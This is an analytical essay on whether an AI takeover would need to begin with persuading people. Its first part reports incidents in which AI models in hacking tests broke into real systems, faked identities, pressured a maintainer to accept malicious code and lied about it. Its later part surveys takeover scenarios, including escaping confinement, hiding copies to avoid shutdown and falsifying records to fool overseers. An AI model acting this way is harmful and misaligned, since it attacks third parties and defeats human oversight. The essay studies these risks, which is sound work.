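A single run can also mislead. The internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. Anthropic later replayed the run many times from that point, for up to ten further actions, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays.

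In July, Anthropic had largely accepted the models' statements that the targets were part of a simulation, but in September it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims based only on what the models said. Its researchers had shown each piece of evidence from the package run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. The deception test is about what people believe, so this doesn't change how the break-ins are classified, but it does make them harder to excuse as honest mistakes by a model that thought it was in an exercise.

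Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercises. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did any of several things, including faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of them in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5. These figures don't show how often the models deceive people, because a run would count even if the model broke in with a guessed password and lied to nobody. Verizon's human element figure similarly combines deception with other causes of breaches.

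Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models did the damage. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress called the company's unwillingness to give them information "deeply concerning". They also complained that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident, which was not yet known, went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents with access to transcripts and employees.

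### More than 600 firewalls in 39 days

A human attacker using AI exploited some of the same weaknesses. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, who seemed to be after money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day.

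The attackers in Poland had also entered through FortiGate devices, but CERT Polska couldn't establish how. AWS saw no sign that the attacker it reported on had exploited a flaw in the devices. That attacker tried commonly reused credentials on management pages that were open to the internet and required only a password.

Like password spraying, these logins pass only the weakness test. An administrator could have taken the management page off the internet, chosen a better password or turned on MFA. AWS doesn't explain where the attacker's credentials came from. If some were stolen through phishing, the attack involved deception at an earlier step, as with Marek's password.

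The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write software. AWS thinks the campaign would otherwise have required a much larger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the later stages, in which the attacker used stolen settings to enter some victims' internal networks and copied their complete databases of credentials. AI may have mattered less for the first logins, since Mirai spread through default logins in 2016, years before such services existed.

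The attacker usually failed when the easy methods didn't work. Their notes recorded repeated failed attempts to exploit flaws that victims had already patched or that the software didn't have. The AI services supplied technically accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a victim's systems differed from the plan, and moved on to easier targets. These failures show the limits of one unskilled person using the AI services available in early 2026. A skilled attacker might have got much further with the same services.

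AWS could read these notes because the attacker had left them, along with AI-generated attack plans, on a server that anyone could access. AWS's account therefore rests partly on the attacker's own files, which provide better evidence than a victim's login records usually do.

### The maintainer who refused

The clearest attempt at social engineering in these cases failed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described it in its *Incident Report* of August 2026. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

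In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project. Anyone can suggest changes to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve them. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The Record reports that the agent posted endorsements from fake accounts and timed some to look like independent opinions. When another user publicly identified the malicious code, the agent rewrote the code's history and claimed it had included the malicious code by accident. The maintainer rejected the change.

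The three tests fit this case poorly because they are worded for attacks that succeed. The maintainer may have believed for a while that the false identities were real people, but that belief didn't help the attack, so the case fails the deception test. It passes the influence test only trivially, because somebody had to read the proposal and turn it down. It fails the weakness test because the maintainer was careful. Under NIST's simplest definition, however, an attempt is enough, and inventing people to win a maintainer's approval is an attempt to trick someone.

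The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. This passes the deception test if a person runs the code because of a false message, but not if a coding tool follows hidden instructions that no person reads. The case of the security company's scanner fails the test for the same reason. One person who received the code was suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment.

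Mythos 5 was responsible for both the PyPI package and the false identities, so a difference between models can't explain why it deceived people in one case and apparently not in the other. A likelier explanation is that a person controlled access to the open-source project, whereas PyPI published the package without anyone approving it. This is only a partial explanation, because the two tests also differed in other ways. AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor told it not to.

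In its technical report, as quoted by Willison, AISI described it as uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was dealing with real people. AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis in October. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed one run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack on the project in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its target was a real person unrelated to the test.

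These results concern the model's willingness to deceive people, not its skill. A single refusal is weak evidence that it lacks the skill, and AISI thought the attempts had come close to succeeding in several cases. The public evidence is also limited. Scientific American reports that AISI declined its interview requests, and in August AISI was still working out the scope of an independent review with METR.

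### What people ask AI to help with

Verizon's 2026 report includes data from Anthropic on 793 misusers of its models. Phishing accounted for 44% of the initial access techniques for which they used AI assistance, and exploiting vulnerabilities accounted for 32%. If these shares don't overlap, the other 24% covers everything else, including any attacks with stolen or guessed passwords.

These figures record what people wanted help with, not what worked, so they don't show that attackers who use AI get in mainly by deceiving people. In Verizon's count of actual breaches, the order is reversed, with exploitation the first step about twice as often as phishing. That doesn't show that AI-assisted phishing works badly, because Verizon's breaches include attacks by people who used no AI.

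Attackers may also ask AI for help mainly with the parts they find difficult. A criminal who writes poor English might use a language model to write a phishing email. Someone with a list of leaked passwords may not need one, because they can use software that other criminals wrote years ago. An attacker who asked for help with phishing, failed at it and then bought a working password might appear in the data only under phishing.

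The FortiGate attacker used AI-generated scripts to organise mass scanning, so some people do ask AI for help with attacks on exposed logins. How often such requests appear in Anthropic's data depends partly on whether Anthropic recognises them as misuse. A request for a fake bank message may be easier to spot than a request for a script that tests a list of logins, because a company's own security staff might also need that script.

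## Whether an AI takeover would need persuasion

The usual worry about an AI takeover is that a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, would seek power to achieve them. Well-known accounts of how this could happen describe both manipulating people and hacking computers. People are central to some of the scenarios, but none of the accounts implies that either method is necessary for every takeover.

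### Manipulation and hacking as alternatives

*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: social manipulation, hacking, improving its own intelligence, planning, developing technology and making money. Bostrom imagines an AI that its makers keep on an isolated computer. It might persuade its gatekeepers to give it internet access, or it might "use its hacking superpower to escape its confinement". If it could neither persuade nor hack, he suggests, it could first make itself more intelligent and then learn one of those skills.

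According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an ability counts as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI could fall far short of that in social manipulation and still talk a help desk technician into resetting a password.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a longer list that also includes hacking and influence over people. He doesn't assume that the AI is skilled at hacking ("it need not be"), and he lists persuasion as only one of four ways it could get people to work for it, along with payment, promises and coercion. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his argument as requiring the AI to outperform the best humans on "some set of tasks" that bring power, such as research, engineering, strategy or persuasion. An AI that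 excelled at engineering but not at persuasion could meet that requirement.

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, relies more on numbers than on exceptional ability. He assumes that training the first AI with roughly human abilities takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then provide

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

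of running time. That is about 300 million years, or enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. In *Cold Takes on AI*, a guide to his posts, Karnofsky writes that an AI would need "just the ability to copy itself to the point where humans are outnumbered". The copies would still need computers that humans couldn't switch off. He suggests they could get these by exploiting security holes, recruiting human allies or both.

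*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) called persuasion "a useful skill" for an AI agent, which could use its influence over people to get more data centres and less regulation. That is a weaker claim than saying the agent would need persuasion to succeed.

### Stories in which people matter more

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a game about an AI in sealed hardware that can communicate only by text. One person plays the AI, another plays a gatekeeper, and they talk for at least two hours. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let it out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" doesn't count. Yudkowsky wrote that "Humans are not secure", so he expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to get out however well it was sealed in.

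He had already played the AI twice, and in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible* he reports winning the first game. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are especially hard to assess because both players were human and had agreed to keep the conversation secret.

The AI in this game needs persuasion because the rules leave it no other way to win. They even forbid it from escaping through a limited internet connection, which Yudkowsky thought a real AI could obviously do. He wanted to test whether an AI could talk its way out, not whether it would need to. Real boxes can also fail without any conversation. Anthropic told its models they had no internet access during its hacking tests, but they did.

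In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, an AI takeover begins without a break-in. A fictional company, OpenBrain, develops an AI called Agent-4, which "doesn't do anything dramatic like try to escape its datacenter". It has no reason to, because the company keeps giving it more responsibility and even lets it run the company's cybersecurity. Agent-4 lies about its research and, when people ask for an explanation, pretends the work is too complicated for them. Signs of its disloyalty emerge, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Its successor, Agent-5, gains influence over the American government by giving good advice, trading favours and lobbying.

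This story comes closest to supporting the view that a takeover starts with deception, because OpenBrain might have shut Agent-4 down if it had known the truth. But Agent-4 doesn't have to persuade a stranger to give it access. Its makers have already done that, and it only needs them to keep trusting it.

The story in *AI 2027* also doesn't require extraordinary persuasion. Its writers are "intentionally not claiming that superintelligent AI can convince any human of anything". They think the plot would work even if Agent-5 were "only as good at politics, lobbying, strategy, charisma, etc. as a typical corporate lobbyist". That is still considerable skill with people, so a system without it couldn't follow this path. But a takeover could happen in another way, and the introduction describes the scenario as "one of many possible futures".

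### The argument that every takeover begins with manipulation

None of these works argues that an AI must always manipulate someone first, but one can build an argument for it from premises that sound reasonable:

1. To take over, an AI needs access to systems that people secure.
2. Every way of getting that access exploits a human failing.
3. Exploiting a human failing is manipulating a human.
4. So every takeover begins with manipulation.

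The first premise is plausible, but the AI may not have to get past any security, because people may give it access. Carlsmith compares advanced AI to a new species of very intelligent chimpanzee that can design vaccines and devise winning strategies for business or war. Even people who knew the risks would find it hard not to use the chimpanzees' abilities, and that would gradually give the chimpanzees influence. An AI might also behave well in testing without deceiving anybody, and start to seek power only when it met new circumstances after its release. A defender of the argument could reply that the AI's makers were careless to release it, which would be the human failing in the second premise.

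The second premise is false if "failing" means a lack of reasonable care, because the technician who called back the hijacked number took reasonable care and the attacker still got in. If "failing" has a broader meaning, the premise is true but not very informative.

The third premise is true only if "manipulating" someone means taking advantage of their lapse, as it would under the weakness test. An attacker who logs in with a factory password takes advantage of a lapse by whoever left it in place, but doesn't deceive or influence that person, so the case fails the other two tests.

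If "social engineering" has its wider meaning, the argument works, but it shows only that every takeover begins with somebody's lapse. An AI can exploit a lapse without any skill with people. Mirai, which couldn't persuade anyone, did so with default logins.

Readers can easily miss the change of meaning because "manipulation" normally suggests dealing with a person. A reader who accepts the conclusion might infer that an AI without social skills would get stuck at the first step. That follows only if "manipulation" has its ordinary meaning, which makes the third premise false.

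### The argument from a single break-in

The opposing argument needs only one example of a break-in in which nobody was influenced:

1. If an AI always had to influence a person first, it could never get into a secured system without doing so.
2. AI systems have got into secured systems apparently without influencing anyone.
3. So it seems that an AI doesn't always have to influence a person first.

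The second premise relies on the break-ins during Anthropic's tests. Anthropic might have missed some contact with a person, but "always" could be right only if it had missed such contact in every case. Even then, Mirai would be a counterexample. It wasn't an AI system in the relevant sense, but an AI system could run the same kind of program.

An AI may find some passwords only because a criminal once tricked their owners into revealing them, as happened to Marek. These cases don't support the claim that the AI needs persuasion, because the criminal had already deceived the owners years earlier.

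The argument refutes little more than the claim that persuasion always comes first. It doesn't show that an AI could complete a takeover, would usually start with a password, or would break in without being told to. Since no AI has taken over anything, someone could still claim that the entry that mattered for a takeover would differ from all of these cases.

### Whether important systems are better defended

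One reason to expect a difference is that an AI seeking power might need access to a bank, a power grid or an AI company's servers, which may be much better defended than the organisations Anthropic's models happened to reach. Carlsmith notes that an AI's skill at hacking matters only relative to "the evolving cybersecurity defenses of its own time". He expects future defenders to have AI systems of their own.

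However, attackers can reach an important system through a less important one. Midnight Blizzard guessed the password to an old test account and went on to read the email of Microsoft's senior leaders. The attackers in Poland reached a heating plant through a wind farm. An AI could also start with a system that nobody considers important.

A rough calculation shows when persuasion makes a difference. Suppose each organisation has a chance p of leaving some weakness that an AI can use without dealing with anyone, and a chance q of employing somebody whom the AI could persuade to let it in. If these chances are independent, the AI's chance of getting into at least one of n organisations is

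1 − (1 − p)ⁿ without persuasion, and

1 − [(1 − p)(1 − q)]ⁿ with it.

The table uses invented values of 0.1% for p and 5% for q.

| Organisations it tries | Chance of entry without persuasion | Chance of entry with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | Nearly 100% |

Persuasion makes the AI about fifty times more likely to get into one particular organisation, but if any of several thousand will do, it will probably get in either way. The formula leaves out the risk that a failed attempt alerts somebody, which could favour either method. Thousands of login attempts can set off alarms, but if the AI made a hundred suspicious phone calls, any of the hundred people it called could report it.

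The objection about better defences is therefore strongest when only a few systems would be useful to the AI. If a copy of the AI needs powerful servers, it can't run on a hacked security camera, and the owners of those servers have more reason to protect them. An AI on a sealed computer is the extreme case, because its only connection to the world may be the person reading its messages.

But even a well-defended system may have a way in that doesn't involve its staff. A bank that has got rid of weak passwords, for example, may still run software with an undiscovered flaw. Karnofsky thought in 2022 that security holes were common and that "reasonably competent people can find many of them". To show that an AI must use persuasion, one would have to show that the defenders have closed every technical route, including the ones they don't know about.

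### Whether attackers would turn to people instead

If every login required MFA and manufacturers stopped shipping default passwords, an AI seeking access might turn to the people who can still grant it. Yudkowsky's remark that humans are not secure suggests why, since these measures would not make people harder to persuade.

Some evidence fits this prediction. In Mandiant's cloud cases, where providers maintain much of the software, phishing was far more common than exploits. Mythos 5 invented false identities to win over a maintainer, but it didn't need to do this to publish its package on PyPI. These comparisons are between different situations, so they don't show that any attacker switched to deceiving people because somebody had closed a technical route.

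Even if attackers do switch to persuasion, they would need it only when no other way in was left. Until then, it would become a more attractive alternative as technical security improved, so an AI's skill with people would matter more. Eliminating default passwords, for example, could make an AI that was bad at persuasion much less dangerous.

Fixing technical weaknesses would still be useful even if it led attackers to target people instead. The freight company could defend against such attacks by having its technicians check callers more carefully, requiring two people to approve a payment and using phishing-resistant logins. The people targeted might also refuse, like the maintainer who refused the malicious code.

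### From a foothold to control

Getting into a few computers would not be enough for an AI to take over. It might also need money, more computing power, a way to get physical work done and some protection against being switched off. Carlsmith lists many such needs, partly to show that getting and keeping power is much harder than seeking it. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who also doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse.

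An AI seems most likely to need people at these later stages. The table draws on possibilities that Bostrom, Carlsmith and Karnofsky describe.

| What the AI might need | A way that depends on influencing people | A way that might not |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Recruit somebody to rent servers for it | Break into servers, or rent them through a website |
| Money | Blackmail somebody or gain influence over a wealthy person | Steal it electronically or trade on financial markets |
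| Physical work | Pay, persuade or threaten workers | Control robots and automated laboratories |
| Protection against shutdown | Win allies who would oppose it | Hide copies on many computers |

The last column is partly speculative. A website may ask a customer to prove who they are, and many kinds of physical work still need people. But the column also depends on how much equipment an AI could control by computer, because the more there is, the fewer people it would have to persuade. Carlsmith points out that automated factories, power grids and weapons would be easier for an AI to control than ones that need human labour, and that there may be many more of them by the time such AI systems exist. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, likewise imagines in *The Adolescence of Technology* a powerful AI that has no body but can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

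If an AI does need human help, Bostrom thinks "a single pair of helping human hands" would probably be enough for a superintelligent one to complete its secret preparations. He repeats Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI orders biological materials online and has to find someone to handle the deliveries. The helper could be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled". All three would pass the influence test, but only fooling the helper would pass the deception test. Bostrom adds that the skill needed to find a gullible person online is "on display every day all over the world".

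That last remark supports part of the objection. An AI would probably have to influence somebody at some stage of a takeover, and a system that could never get anyone to do anything would be at a real disadvantage. But that doesn't mean influencing people would always have to come first. The AI also wouldn't need to be eloquent if it could offer somebody money.

An AI may also need to deceive people without persuading them in conversation. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that exploit security holes in a company's servers and create "fakery" to seem to be working for the company while they pursue their own plans. If a manager looks at the false records and leaves the systems running, the case passes the deception test, because the manager's false belief helps the attack. But falsifying records is a technical skill, and a model that performed badly in conversation might do it well, so tests of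 persuasion might not reveal the danger.

The gap between a foothold and control also gives people time to respond. Carlsmith thinks they may notice and correct many attempts to seize power, and that serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and better safety practices. He also warns that an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be hard to get rid of. A company that finds the first stolen password quickly can change it, but that won't remove copies already running elsewhere.

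### Recruiting people honestly

An AI could also win allies without lying to them. Karnofsky lists "genuine promises" among the ways it might recruit people, alongside manipulation, deception and threats. His example is an AI that tells people it will probably end up in charge and that "we'll treat you better when we do". If the AI believes this and intends to keep its word, a person who agrees to help may not have been deceived.

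Such a recruit is like the clerk who gives an activist a password after hearing the truth about the freight company's waste. Both cases meet the influence test but not the deception test. A model that never lied could therefore still get help from people. Training staff to recognise false claims wouldn't stop such a model, because it might not make any.

If the AI didn't intend to keep its promise, the same words would be deception, and someone reading the messages might be unable to tell. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the person playing the AI may claim to be honest, but the gatekeeper can't know whether the claim is true.

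Limiting what one recruit can do would help. Yudkowsky suggested a variant of his game in which the AI must convince all or most of a committee. If it had a 10% chance of convincing each of three people, and their decisions were independent, it would convince all three only 0.1% of the time. Real decisions are rarely independent, since an argument that persuades one member may persuade the others. The fraudsters in the Medidata case got three employees to cooperate by posing as the company's president, and the committee in *AI 2027* votes to keep using Agent-4.

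An AI could also recruit people honestly, before or after breaking into a computer, but having that option doesn't make persuasion necessary for the first entry.

### What follows under each test

The table applies the three tests to an AI trying to get into its first system. "Weak at persuasion" means it can't reliably get people to do what it wants, honestly or dishonestly. The second question is whether that weakness alone would keep it out.

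| Test | Is persuasion needed for first entry? | Would a model weak at persuasion be safe on this count? | Which defence helps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception test | No. It could use a guessed password or an open system without giving anyone a false belief | No. It could still get in by technical means | Checking callers' identities and using phishing-resistant logins would stop some deception, but not every technical entry |
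| Influence test | No. It could get in without changing what anyone did | No, for the same reason. It would be safer only where people controlled every way in | Requiring a second person's approval and limiting each employee's access would also help against bribes, threats and honest recruitment |
| Weakness test | Only if "persuasion" includes taking advantage of a lapse, which takes no skill with people | No. The lapse may have happened long before the AI arrived | MFA, unique passwords, secure default settings and prompt software updates |
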